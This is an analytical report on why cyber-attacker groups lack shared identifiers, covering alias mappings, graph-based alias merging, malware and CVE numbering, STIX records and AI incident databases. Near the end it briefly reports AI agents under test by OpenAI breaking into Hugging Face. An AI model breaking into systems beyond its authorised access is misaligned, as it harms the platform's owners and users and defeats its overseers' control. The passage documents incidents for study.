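A committee lawyer asked Tamene why seven months of contact with the FBI had produced so little. He said that several things probably contributed and that he couldn't rank them. If his team had known that the Dukes were APT29, they could have found more reports and more traces to search for, but they would still have needed logs that contained those traces. His testimony is first-hand evidence that a confusing name may have slowed a response, but it doesn't show by how much. No documented case seems to isolate the effect of a name from everything else that went wrong.

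### Naming beside missing data

Some analysts regard inconsistent names as a minor irritant. Forrester argues that security teams rarely act on an attacker's name and that consistent names alone won't make an organisation safer. In its view, indicators, techniques and the likely effect on a particular organisation matter much more. The security firm Sophos goes further in *Enough attribution to count*. It considers attribution often unnecessary outside law enforcement and wants defenders to concentrate on recognising patterns of behaviour quickly. Sophos says these patterns also help it find matching research by other firms, which suggests that a shared name isn't the only way to connect two reports.

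The evidence supports this view for detecting and blocking attacks. Each of the two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues studied lacked most of what the other knew, and a perfect dictionary of names wouldn't have changed that. Such a dictionary would also be hard to write without more sharing. Roa and colleagues agree that inconsistent names make reports harder to merge, but add that a common standard would require vendors to share private telemetry.

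The number of complaints about inconsistent names and missing data is a poor guide to which does more harm. The customers Bouwman and colleagues interviewed were mainly trying to save their analysts' time, and worried much less about attacks their vendors had missed. Practitioners may complain so readily about names because an analyst notices the time lost looking up five aliases, whereas nobody notices a report that never arrived.

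But inconsistent names are more than a "minor irritant" when investigators have little else to work with. The FBI gave Tamene's team a fragment of a web address and a name. If it had also given them times and IP addresses, they could have searched their logs without relying on the name. Instead, the name was their only way to find other people's research, and it led them to a single article. Missing data is the larger problem, but it also makes a confusing name more harmful.

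## How names are mapped to one another and where the mappings fail

Yared Tamene's team at the DNC could have learned from a list of aliases that "the Dukes" were APT29. Such a list is a simple mapping, meaning a table or graph that links names in one naming system to names in another. Some people compile mappings from public reports. Since 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have also published one that their analysts built by comparing the firms' private evidence.

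### Lists compiled from public reports

To compile a mapping, someone reads vendors' reports, notes where a vendor equates its own group with another firm's, and adds the name to a list. Roa and colleagues counted the entries in four well-known public lists in 2025:

| List | Maintainer | Actors | Average aliases per actor | Most aliases for one actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP Galaxy | The MISP project | 341 | 3.55 | 39 |
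| Malpedia | Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute | 314 | 3.85 | 41 |
| Threat Group Cards | ETDA, a Thai government agency | 270 | 4.98 | 46 |
| APT Groups and Operations | Florian Roth and other volunteers | 237 | 4.24 | 26 |

These lists are free, and they cover vendors that don't cooperate with each other. Bouwman and colleagues, for example, could use Roth's spreadsheet to compare two vendors that had never matched their names.

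People who compile lists of aliases mostly see only what vendors publish, and the lists usually don't show which vendor coined each alias. Old aliases also stay on the lists, and there may be nobody in a position to correct them. Vidal, an analyst at the threat intelligence firm SecAlliance, points out that a group's members may retire, change teams or go to prison. The firm that first described the group may also close its research team or put its later reports behind a paywall.

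Some vendors publish their own lists. Secureworks, which now belongs to Sophos, began a "Rosetta stone" of group names in 2020, according to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025). Unit 42 lists aliases for its constellation-themed groups and names the vendor for a few of them, such as "Mint Sandstorm (Microsoft)". One alias, "Pink Sandstrom", is a misspelling of Microsoft's Pink Sandstorm, so an exact-match search for the correct name would miss it.

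### Comparing private evidence

In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published the first version of their joint mapping. CrowdStrike reported that analysts at the two firms had "deconflicted" more than 80 actors, meaning they had worked out how the firms' names for them matched. It gave the example of Microsoft's Secret Blizzard and its own VENOMOUS BEAR, which the analysts agreed were the same Russian group. CrowdStrike noted that in earlier mappings, outside researchers had to judge from public information whether two companies were tracking the same group.

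Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described another early result to Satter and Vicens (2025, *'Forest Blizzard' vs 'Fancy Bear'*). He said the project had helped his analysts connect Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into US telecoms networks, with a group they called Operator Panda.

Analysts who can see both firms' evidence should make better matches than a volunteer comparing two blog posts, but outsiders can't check their work. Microsoft publishes a table with each group's country or motive and its other names, but no evidence or confidence level for any match. The table lists FamousSparrow as another name for Salt Typhoon, but Lyons, a reporter at The Register, noted that ESET considers FamousSparrow a distinct cluster. Trend Micro and other vendors had asked Microsoft for details of how Salt Typhoon worked so they could link the attacks to groups they already tracked.

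The mapping was also awkward to use at first. heise online's *APT and cybercrime gangs* criticized CrowdStrike's version for being an Excel file inside a ZIP archive. Microsoft offered a web table and a machine-readable file, but neither firm provided a search page. An analyst responding to an attack would have to download the file, unpack it and look through it by hand.

It is unclear whether any other company has joined the project. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* promised contributions from Google's Mandiant and from Unit 42. A year later, Google introduced another naming system, as CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion* pointed out. Google Threat Intelligence Group said its platform would preserve other vendors' aliases, but its announcement didn't mention the joint mapping. Unit 42 added Microsoft's and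 CrowdStrike's names to some of its entries, but in September 2026 its list was still dated 1 August 2025. Neither company seems to have published a reconciliation of its names with the other firms'.

Microsoft updates its table. The spreadsheet version is dated 6 March (Microsoft, 2026), and an earlier edition came out in January. But the mapping still does not reflect at least one important change at CrowdStrike.

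CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (29 January 2026) divided a North Korean group into three. CrowdStrike had re-examined its old data and concluded that specialised teams had emerged since 2018. PRESSURE CHOLLIMA carries out the largest cryptocurrency thefts, GOLDEN CHOLLIMA steals smaller amounts more regularly, and the name LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA now refers only to a team that spies on manufacturers, defence firms and similar targets. All three still share some tools and infrastructure.

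In April 2026, Microsoft's table still listed LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA beside four of Microsoft's own groups (Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet) and included neither of CrowdStrike's new names. Jade Sleet may match PRESSURE CHOLLIMA, because CrowdStrike connects PRESSURE CHOLLIMA to malware that others track as TraderTraitor, and Unit 42 gives both TraderTraitor and Jade Sleet as aliases of one group. This is only a guess, since it relies on a name that one firm applies to malware and another to people. Microsoft and CrowdStrike could confirm the match from their own evidence, as their project was meant to do.

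### Turning the lists into a graph

*Hesperus is Phosphorus*, the study by Roa and colleagues, combined the four public lists with those of MITRE, Microsoft, Secureworks and Palo Alto Networks. Its title refers to the ancient Greek names for the Evening Star and the Morning Star, which turned out to be the same planet, Venus. The researchers wanted to find out how many attackers remain once all the aliases are put together. Their software, HiP, works in five steps:

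1. It extracts actor names and lists of aliases from the sources, and sorts the names by vendor where it recognises a pattern. For example, a G followed by four digits is a MITRE name. The researchers corrected the results by hand.
2. It normalises the spelling. "Kimsuki" becomes "Kimsuky", and additions such as "The" and "Group" disappear. The software also removes spaces and dashes and puts everything in capitals, so that "apt32", "APT 32" and "APT-32" all become APT32.
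3. It attaches the vendor's name, as in MANDIANT:APT29. Of the 3,287 names, 1,980 didn't fit any naming system it knew and got the label UNK, for unknown.
4. It builds a graph in which each name is a point. A line, or edge, joins two names if at least one of the eight mappings gives one as an alias of the other. The software also records how many mappings support each edge.
5. It finds the connected components, which are sets of names that can be reached from one another by following edges. Each component supposedly represents one attacker.

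The fifth step makes the method both powerful and risky. If MISP links name A to name B and Malpedia links B to C, all three end up in the same component, even if nobody has ever compared A with C.

The software grouped the 3,287 names into 977 components, which Roa and colleagues call alias clusters. About 62% of the clusters contained a single name, 90% had four or fewer, and only 2%, or about 20, had 15 or more. Most attackers in the data therefore have few known aliases, and the confusion centres on a small number of famous groups. These figures may understate the confusion, though, because a name can also be alone in its cluster if nobody has matched it yet.

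The researchers then found that clusters with more names tended to have more reports about them (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) and more vendors publishing on them (0.88). The number of names was also strongly related to the number of years a cluster had been studied, but that relationship didn't follow a straight line.

Some of this correlation comes from how the researchers counted reports. For each cluster, they added up the reports on all its names, so a cluster that wrongly combined two groups would have more names and more reports.

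Combining names can also bring together information about an attacker's tools. One Malpedia entry, which lists TA416 and three other names, is linked to six malware families. In the graph, those four names belong to a cluster of 81 aliases linked to 321 malware families. Roa and colleagues divide 321 by 6 to get an "intelligence gain" of 53.5, the highest in the study. For entries that already listed 30% to 60% of their cluster's names, the gain was usually between 1 and 8.

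A high gain doesn't necessarily mean the mappings are correct, because adding names to a cluster can only raise the score, even if the names don't belong there. If the 81 aliases cover several separate groups, a defender preparing for TA416 would get a long list of malware that TA416 has never used. The software could repeat this mistake for dozens of names at once.

### What a single doubtful link can do

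The largest cluster shows how far such a mistake can spread. It contains 514 names, nearly a sixth of those in the study, and treating it as one attacker would make them all aliases of one another.

Each of the *n* names in a cluster can be paired with *n* − 1 others. The product *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so the cluster has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 alias pairs. For 514 names, that is 514 × 513 / 2 = 131,841.

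Only one edge connects the two parts of this cluster, a set of 114 names and a set of 400. The smaller set includes Lazarus and Andariel, which belong to North Korean groups, and the larger includes many Chinese groups. The edge joins Operation DarkSeoul, in the smaller set, to BRONZE EDISON, a Secureworks name in the larger one. Roa and colleagues traced it to a Secureworks profile that lists Dark Seoul as an alias of BRONZE EDISON. Microsoft, however, lists DarkSeoul under Onyx Sleet, a North Korean group.

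Without this edge, the cluster separates into two:

- the smaller part has 114 × 113 / 2 = 6,441 pairs;
- the larger part has 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs.

Together the two groups contain 86,241 pairs, almost 35% fewer than before. The 45,600 missing pairs are those that linked one of the 114 names to one of the 400, since 114 × 400 = 45,600. A single line in one vendor's profile had made each of the 114 names an alias of each of the 400.

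An edge like this is called a cut edge, or bridge, because removing it splits a component in two. Software can easily find all the bridges in a graph, but it can't determine which are wrong. A temporary label such as UNC2630 might have only one edge connecting it to the rest of its cluster and still be a correct alias. Roa and colleagues also caution that outsiders generally can't tell from public information whether a vendor's claim is right.

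A wrong edge that attaches one name to a cluster of 20 names creates 20 false pairs, but one that joins two clusters of 200 creates 40,000. It therefore makes sense to have a person check the bridges between large clusters first.

The 400 names that remain almost certainly don't belong to one group either, but looking for bridges does little to separate them. Many are tied together through Winnti, the malware that became a group name, and there are so many edges between them that removing any single edge changes little.

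### Where the false links come from

Some of the errors began with accurate reports. After the break-in at the DNC, the US government used the name Grizzly Steppe for the Russian hacking operation. It reported that two different groups had taken part. APT29 got in during the summer of 2015, and APT28 followed in the spring of 2016.

Grizzly Steppe was the name of an operation involving both APT28 and APT29, but MISP's list gave it as an alias of APT29. The graph also linked it to APT28, so the software treated APT28 and APT29 as the same group. No other mapping supported the link between Grizzly Steppe and APT29, and Mandiant, which coined both APT names, had never equated the two groups.

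At the DNC, a defender who believed that APT28 and APT29 were the same group might have stopped looking after finding APT28, leaving APT29 inside the network.

Another error involved two operations that happened to have the same name. In December 2015, a group called DarkHotel used a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash Player in what became known as Operation Daybreak. A few months later, a different group, APT37, also known as Reaper, exploited a Flash flaw in another campaign called Operation Daybreak. ETDA warns on both groups' pages in its encyclopedia that the two operations are not the same. But one of the mappings did not reflect this warning, so the software treated them as one operation and joined the two groups through it.

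In both cases, somebody had already published the information that would have prevented the error, but it was in a sentence meant for human readers, and the alias lists had no place to record it.

Such errors are more likely when a list mixes groups with other things, such as malware. Satter and Vicens recall the confusion over a US government report on hacking attempts against the 2016 election. The report included 48 nicknames for Russian groups and malicious programs. Someone who copied such a list into an alias field would record the names of malware as aliases for the people who used it.

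### Why overlaps can't be chained

The software's method would be sound if every edge meant "is the same as", because that relation is transitive. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But many edges mean something looser, such as "overlaps with", which isn't transitive.

Suppose three firms investigate seven break-ins. The first firm's cluster contains break-ins 1, 2 and 3, the second's contains 3, 4 and 5, and the third's contains 5, 6 and 7. The first and second clusters share break-in 3, and the second and third share break-in 5. Someone who matched clusters because they overlap would conclude that the first and third were the same attacker, even though those two clusters share no break-ins.

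Other relations between groups cause the same problem. Two groups can take part in one operation, use the same malware, or belong to the same intelligence service or larger organisation, and still be separate. Unit 42 lists "Lazarus Group" as an alias of two North Korean groups, Jumpy Pisces and Slow Pisces. Its descriptions make clear that it considers them offshoots of Lazarus with different jobs, but software that reads only the aliases would merge them.

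The Microsoft table has the same problem, even though analysts at Microsoft and CrowdStrike compared their evidence. It matches CrowdStrike's WICKED PANDA to both Brass Typhoon and Leopard Typhoon, Microsoft's current names for BARIUM and LEAD. Microsoft had separated those two groups to clear up the confusion over Winnti. Both matches may be right if CrowdStrike's category is broader, but anyone who combines them will treat Microsoft's two groups as one.

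Microsoft's own lookup tool, a short query it publishes for its security products, avoids this. The query returns every row containing a given name but doesn't search for the other names in those rows. A search for WICKED PANDA should return two groups, and the analyst has to decide which one fits the case.

Even chains of genuine "same as" claims become less reliable as they get longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five claims in a chain are right is only about 77%. The errors may not be independent, because compilers can copy from each other. For the same reason, two lists that agree aren't always separate evidence.

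A more careful mapping would state whether two names refer to the same group, one group is part of the other, or the groups overlap. It would also record who made the claim and when. Software could then treat only equivalent names as interchangeable, and an analyst could find out what a doubtful claim was based on.

### Is translating names enough?

Some critics wanted Microsoft and CrowdStrike to go much further than cross-referencing the names they give attackers. *Call Them What They Are*, published by Just Security, a US forum on law and national security, welcomed the project but called for a single public naming system that no vendor controls. It argued that names like Fancy Bear glamorise attackers and hide who they are. Such names can also mislead. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound closely related, but the first spies on telecoms companies, while the second prepares to disrupt American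 infrastructure.

Just Security disputed that a common naming system was impractical, citing NATO's standard names for aircraft and missiles and the disease codes that doctors use around the world. It suggested that governments could attribute attacks more quickly, under plain names, and use public contracts and cyber insurance terms to encourage vendors to adopt those names.

Forrester expected vendors to keep their own methods and more modestly proposed an open service that would translate all their aliases for an attacker into a single identifier. It preferred that a neutral organisation run the service, since vendors may have branding and marketing interests. The service would also need to include vendors outside the project, or customers would have to maintain a second translation table for them.

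The companies replied that they had never intended to create a single standard. Microsoft told Lyons that imposing one would be technologically challenging and might affect intelligence, and Meyers described the aim as "mapping, not mandating". Luke McNamara of Google conceded that marketing was one reason for the separate names, but said they exist mainly because firms see different things and attribute attacks differently.

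The companies' argument is stronger than Just Security's, because rival firms usually can't go back and examine the same break-in. By contrast, several countries can photograph the same aircraft, and a doctor can examine a patient again. Roa and colleagues make a similar comparison with astronomy, where catalogues give each star's position, so anyone can look at the same spot and find the matching entry in another catalogue. Even if governments made every firm use the name "Russian military intelligence unit 1", the firms could still disagree about which attacks that unit had carried out.

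This reply works less well against Forrester's proposal, which would let vendors keep their names and their judgements. A neutral editor could have added PRESSURE CHOLLIMA and GOLDEN CHOLLIMA to a shared table as soon as CrowdStrike announced them, with a note that nobody had yet matched them to Microsoft's groups. Deciding what the single identifier would refer to is harder. Before the split, LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA would have needed either one identifier that covered four Microsoft groups or four identifiers for what CrowdStrike considered one group. Whoever made that choice would need both firms' evidence to choose well.

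Juan-Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne was the most dismissive, telling Satter and Vicens that the project was "branding-marketing-fairy dust" unless companies stopped hoarding information. That seems too harsh, given that the project helped CrowdStrike's analysts connect Salt Typhoon with Operator Panda. Mappings have also made it much easier to find other firms' research on well-known attackers, and have made it possible for outsiders to compare vendors' data.

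But Guerrero-Saade is right that a published table can't replace the evidence behind it. CrowdStrike's customers can learn from Microsoft's table that Operator Panda is Salt Typhoon, but they can't see which break-ins led the analysts to that conclusion. Nor can ESET use the table to settle whether FamousSparrow is the same group. An analyst can use a mapping to decide which reports to read, but still has to compare their contents before treating two groups as one.

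## Why software flaws got a shared identifier and attackers did not

Forrester's proposed identifier for each attacker has a well-known precedent in CVE, the catalogue of numbered software flaws that MITRE has run since 1999. Competing companies use CVE numbers while still doing their own research. Two other projects tried to give malicious programs a common label, one by setting naming rules and the other by assigning numbers, but confusion over names persisted. All three projects help to explain why attackers still have no shared identifier.

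### CARO's names for viruses

Researchers named many early viruses after the town or university where they were found, so a virus that turned up in several places could get several names. Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, recalls a user whose scanners reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought she had five viruses, and when removing one stopped all the warnings, she decided that the other four had gone into hiding.

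In 1991, Bontchev and two other members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, formed a committee to reduce the confusion. Under CARO's original convention, a full name had up to four parts, beginning with the virus's family and ending with its exact variant. The committee grouped viruses with similar code into families, which helped antivirus companies because related viruses can often be detected and removed in similar ways.

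At first, the committee also chose the names. Its members met at conferences and worked through the known viruses, which they could do while there were fewer than about 10,000. By the mid-2000s, Bontchev estimated that there were nearly 250,000 malicious programs, and more than 5,000 new ones often appeared in a month. CARO's rules still explained how to construct a name, but not which name a particular program should have, so one company could call a virus Win32/MyDoom.BQ and another could call it Win32/MyDoom.ED without either breaking the rules.

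Bontchev thought a reference collection of all known malware could settle such cases, but saw no practical way to run one. Almost everyone with the necessary skills already worked for an antivirus company. If the collection were open to anyone, virus writers would get hold of it. If only trusted members had access, a newcomer who submitted a sample would have to wait for its name while competitors used the sample to improve their products.

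Researchers did better with macro viruses, which hide in office documents. Several companies contributed to a tool that computed identifying data from a virus, and researchers could post this data to a mailing list without sending the virus itself. They had no equally good tool for most other malware.

CARO had no power to enforce its names either. Bontchev describes it as a group of friends, many of whom couldn't impose a name on their own employers. Changing a name was also expensive once a company had used it in press releases and manuals. But companies could adopt CARO's format without agreeing on the names, and Microsoft still uses it to name malware.

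### A number for each outbreak

MITRE tried numbering malware instead. Its Common Malware Enumeration (CME) project, sponsored by the US government's computer emergency team, began issuing numbers in April 2005. MITRE's *About CME* explains that vendors would keep their own names and add a CME number so that customers could match the different names. In spring 2004, several variants of the Netsky, Mydoom and Bagle worms had appeared within days of each other, and network administrators had struggled to tell whether their antivirus products covered them all.

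Only authorised organisations could request a number, and they had to provide a sample of the malware. MITRE's server encrypted the sample and sent it to the other participants. *The CME Process* (Beck, 2006) explains that the server picked numbers at random so that nobody could guess the next one and assign it without permission. After issuing a number, the server paused automatic issuing for two hours. Anyone who requested a number during the pause saw a list of other recent requests, and the participants compared samples to decide whether the malware was new.

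Even when participants had the samples, they needed detailed rules about what counted as one threat. Malware that used a different port got a new CME number, but malware that differed only in how its author had compressed it did not. All the files in an outbreak shared one number, so a file used in two outbreaks could have two numbers. Under these rules, the Bagle malware that appeared on a single day in March 2005 would have needed five numbers.

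The project didn't last long. Seltzer (2008), in *CME RIP*, counted 39 entries, the last from January 2007. MITRE explained in its closing notice, *Common Malware Enumeration (CME™)*, that worldwide outbreaks had given way to smaller, targeted attacks in late 2006, so the public had less need for shared identifiers.

Seltzer put more weight on timing. People were most confused in the first hours of an outbreak, but MITRE couldn't tell whether an outbreak deserved a number until its scale was clear. By the time analysts had also matched the vendors' names, the crisis was probably over. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky told Seltzer that his company received tens of thousands of new samples a day, and he couldn't see how CME would keep up. He added that the press had ignored the label CME-24 and called the worm KamaSutra.

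MITRE's explanation is probably incomplete, because the project had critics before the threat changed. eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005) reports that analysts at a conference in Dublin questioned CME's value and its dependence on the big antivirus companies. When MITRE extended CME to the most common malware in November 2006, it expected vendors to submit only a handful of programs. The project failed even though participants received each other's samples, which is more than most threat intelligence firms share about attackers.

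### The life of a CVE number

Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can see a patient's appointments in a clinic's booking software by changing a number in the web address. The researcher reports the flaw to the software's maker and asks for a CVE number.

CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign these numbers. Each has an agreed scope, such as all of one company's products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's maker, the first opportunity to assign a number. If no CNA covers the product, the researcher can ask MITRE, the CNA of last resort. Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and the CVE Board settles disputes about scope that can't be resolved at lower levels. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), there were more than 500 CNAs by May 2026.

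The CNA has to decide whether the report describes any flaws and, if so, how many. To count them, it considers whether each problem can be fixed without fixing the others. If one error can only occur when another triggers it, the two normally count as a single flaw. If the maker accepts that its product has a flaw, other CNAs should normally agree.

According to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, a number starts as "reserved", which means that a CNA has set it aside but hasn't published the details. The researcher and the maker can use it privately while they work on a fix, then include it in their first public warning. Sometimes the warning comes out before the CNA publishes the record, and the CVE Program has a form for reporting these cases.

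The number becomes "published" once the CNA fills in and releases its record. It can also become "rejected", for example because the problem turned out not to be a flaw or already had a number. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older set of instructions, mentions typing errors in security warnings as another reason. When several numbers refer to one flaw, the program keeps one and rejects the rest. Rejected numbers stay on the list, usually with the reason, so anyone who finds one in an old report can see that it is no longer valid.

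The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then copies published records and adds details, including a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products. It can revise these details without changing the number. NVD doesn't add them to every record, and it gives some records the status "not scheduled".

### Funding and governance since 2025

In April 2025, MITRE's government contract to run CVE was about to expire. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE said the website would stay online but list no new flaws after 16 April. MITRE's Yosry Barsoum warned that an interruption would harm national vulnerability databases, security products and the teams that respond to attacks.

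CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors CVE, extended the contract just in time. Hartman, a senior CISA official, said the problem had been "a contract administration issue", not a lack of funding. Even so, the scare showed how much depended on one contract. Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025) reports that several CVE Board members set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to protect the program's stability and independence.

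The program's funding is no longer in immediate danger. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that MITRE and CISA had renegotiated the contract, and unnamed sources said CVE now appeared to have a protected place in CISA's budget. The disagreement over who should run the program continues. CISA argues that a private operator would have conflicts of interest, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a successor that several governments would fund and oversee.

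Europe has taken on a larger role within the existing system. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became a Root in November 2025. *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (Bada, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ENISA supervised 20 organisations, eight of which had moved from MITRE's supervision. The EU also has its own vulnerability database, but builds it on CVE numbers. In 2025 the Luxembourg response team CIRCL launched a more independent alternative, GCVE. Its participants can issue their own numbers without getting them from a central body, and it has a way of including existing CVE numbers. Even projects that want to depend less on MITRE keep CVE numbers, probably because so many other systems already use them.

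CVE's more pressing problem in late 2026 is volume. The catalogue began with 321 entries (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*). CNAs had published more than 67,000 in 2026 by 18 September, and one forecast put the year's total at 96,000 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) attributes the growth to researchers who use AI to find flaws. CISA published a plan for better records in September, but set no targets or deadlines.

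The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other organisations' software. The companies would have to check for duplicates, have a person validate their findings and, if the software's maker isn't a CNA, wait 72 hours in case the maker preferred to get a number elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) is already a CNA for its own products, so it can give a flaw in ChatGPT a number that the whole industry will recognise, but it has no comparable number for a person who misuses ChatGPT.

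### Names, numbers and records for attackers

The threat-sharing project MISP has tried to make attackers' names more orderly, and Dulaunoy's *Recommendations on naming threat actors* sets out its guidelines. Before inventing a name, an analyst must search existing lists and reuse any name that already refers to the same attacker. A new name must be unique and should be a single word that isn't in the dictionary. It must not come from the attacker's tools or techniques, or reveal anything sensitive about a case. TA-505 is a good name under these rules, but ShadyRAT is a bad one because people could confuse the group with a piece of malware.

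These guidelines would have ruled out "Winnti Group", and they make names easier to search for. But vendors can ignore them, and Microsoft's Midnight Blizzard consists of two ordinary words. The rule about reusing names helps only analysts who already know that two clusters belong to the same attacker.

MITRE's G-numbers look more like CVE numbers, but MITRE's own editors assign every G-number, based on public reports. A group that vendors describe only to paying customers won't get one. Roa and colleagues found 175 groups in MITRE's list, about half as many as in MISP's. If two vendors disagree about whether APT29 carried out an attack, the editors can't check the vendors' private evidence, so a G-number identifies only MITRE's current view of a group.

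STIX, the OASIS format for exchanging threat intelligence, lets each organisation publish its own records with its own identifiers, so organisations don't have to agree on a group's boundaries. Version 2.1 has two main types of record for attackers. A "threat-actor" record describes a person, group or organisation. An "intrusion-set" record describes behaviour and resources that appear to belong to one organisation, even if nobody knows which. An analyst can therefore publish a cluster of activity before attributing it to anyone.

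Volexity, for example, could have recorded its view that Dark Halo was FireEye's UNC2452 as follows (the codes, times and confidence value are invented):

```json
{
  "type": "intrusion-set",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "intrusion-set--6d2f0c1e-4b7a-4c53-9e18-2a7f5b90d3c4",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--b81f9a36-07de-4e42-a5c1-93f0d6e7284b",
  "created": "2020-12-14T18:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2020-12-14T18:00:00.000Z",
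  "name": "Dark Halo",
  "aliases": ["UNC2452"],
  "confidence": 70
}
```

The identifier consists of the record's type and a random code. The "created_by_ref" field points to another record, which would describe Volexity. Confidence runs from 0 to 100 and applies to the whole record, so a reader can't tell whether Volexity is 70% sure of the cluster or of the alias. The alias field also doesn't show that UNC2452 was FireEye's name.

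A separate "relationship" record can solve both problems. It links two identifiers and has its own author, date and confidence value. Volexity could use one to mark its cluster as a "duplicate-of" FireEye's, and FireEye could publish a weaker "related-to" link until it was sure. Either firm could also link its cluster to a "threat-actor" record for the SVR with "attributed-to". The standard has no ready-made relationship for two clusters that partly overlap. Organisations can define their own, but other firms' software may not be able to process it.

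STIX recommends computing the identifier for an IP address from the address itself, so two companies that record the same address will independently get the same identifier. An attacker has nothing comparable to compute an identifier from, so if two firms investigate the same hackers, their records will have different random identifiers until somebody links them.

### What made CVE work

CVE had four advantages that the other attempts mostly lacked:

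| | CARO names | CME numbers | CVE numbers | Threat actor names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others inspect the thing? | Yes, with a sample | Yes, participants got samples | Usually | Rarely |
| Does the label imply little? | No, it implies related code | Yes | Yes | G-numbers do, but many names imply a country or motive |
| Can many bodies assign it? | Yes, but their names clash | No, one server issued them | Yes, within agreed scopes | Vendors choose their own names, and only MITRE issues G-numbers |
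| Do companies have a strong reason to use it? | No | No | Yes | No |

Four cases are too few to show how much each advantage mattered. But CME had the first two and still failed, so being able to inspect the evidence and using a plain number aren't enough.

Anyone with a copy of the clinic's booking software can check the researcher's report. Outsiders have more trouble checking flaws in online services, but the company that runs the service can check them. CNAs can also use fixes to count flaws, because two problems that need separate fixes are normally two flaws. Analysts have no similar test for whether two hacking teams are one group. Firms can compare indicators, much as researchers compared data on macro viruses, but attackers share and replace their indicators.

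A CNA claims very little by assigning a CVE number, so it can assign one before anybody knows how serious the flaw is. Mandiant claims equally little by assigning a UNC number, and can do so just as early. The difficulty begins when a second firm uses the number. If Microsoft had labelled an intrusion UNC2452, it would have been asserting that FireEye's intruder was also responsible for that intrusion, which outsiders can't easily test.

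More than 500 organisations can assign CVE numbers without constant clashes because most products have an obvious maker, but there is no obvious organisation to number an attacker. FireEye, Microsoft and the US government could all have asked to number the SolarWinds intruder, and the first to find a group may know the least about it. If firms divided the work by victim, a group that had broken into 70 organisations could end up with 70 numbers. AI companies could each number the accounts on their own platforms, but the invented company Alder already did that with A-31, and the number didn't help Birch.

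Software makers also have strong reasons to take part in CVE. Their customers' security products look up flaws by CVE number, and a maker that becomes a CNA gets the first chance to number and describe its own flaws. If it makes researchers accept terms that interfere with assigning and publishing a number, it loses that first chance and another CNA can assign the number instead. A security vendor that ignores a shared number for an attacker loses little, and can keep a name that helps its marketing. Governments and large customers could change this by requiring shared identifiers in their contracts, as Just Security suggested for plain names.

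Delays would be less of a problem in assigning identifiers to attackers than they were for CME. Outbreaks were often over before a CME number could help, but vendors track groups such as APT29 for years, so a number that arrived months late would still be useful. AI companies may have less time, since a user like the one Alder banned can open an account elsewhere the next day.

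## How AI incident databases identify and merge events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) numbers events involving AI, much as the CVE program numbers software flaws. An editor can open a numbered record before anyone knows who was responsible for the event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names the CVE program as one of the project's inspirations.

Telling two events apart can be as hard as telling two groups of hackers apart. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one record of the break-in. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has at least ten.

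### From news reports to a record

AIID's editors keep reports separate from the incidents they describe. A report is a source document, such as a news article, court filing or company statement. An incident ID identifies the editors' own short account of what happened, which many reports can support. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, the editors file its notice under the existing incident ID.

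Before creating a new ID, an editor searches for existing records of the event. The source must describe a specific event that harmed or nearly harmed someone. The event isn't an AI incident if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

Campaigns are harder to divide into incidents. An operation that produced hundreds of fake videos can be a single incident if the same people ran it with the same tools and aim. Editors can also give one attack within the campaign its own ID if it has a distinct victim, date or consequence, and link its record to the campaign's. If the same AI system later causes similar harm in a similar way, editors may file the new event as a "variant" of the old one.

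The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automates this work. According to the OECD, a media-monitoring platform scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million stories a day. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how AIM takes news events with AI-related tags from this kind of service. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

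Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compare these two databases with two others and with their own registry, AIR:

| Database | What one record covers | Sources | Identifier | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident | News, court filings, official and company statements | A number, such as 1604 | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems |
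| OECD AIM | An incident or hazard | News | A headline, with no number on the page | Summary, industry, type of harm, who was affected |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Public sources | An AIAAIC number | Sector, operator, system, risk, harm |
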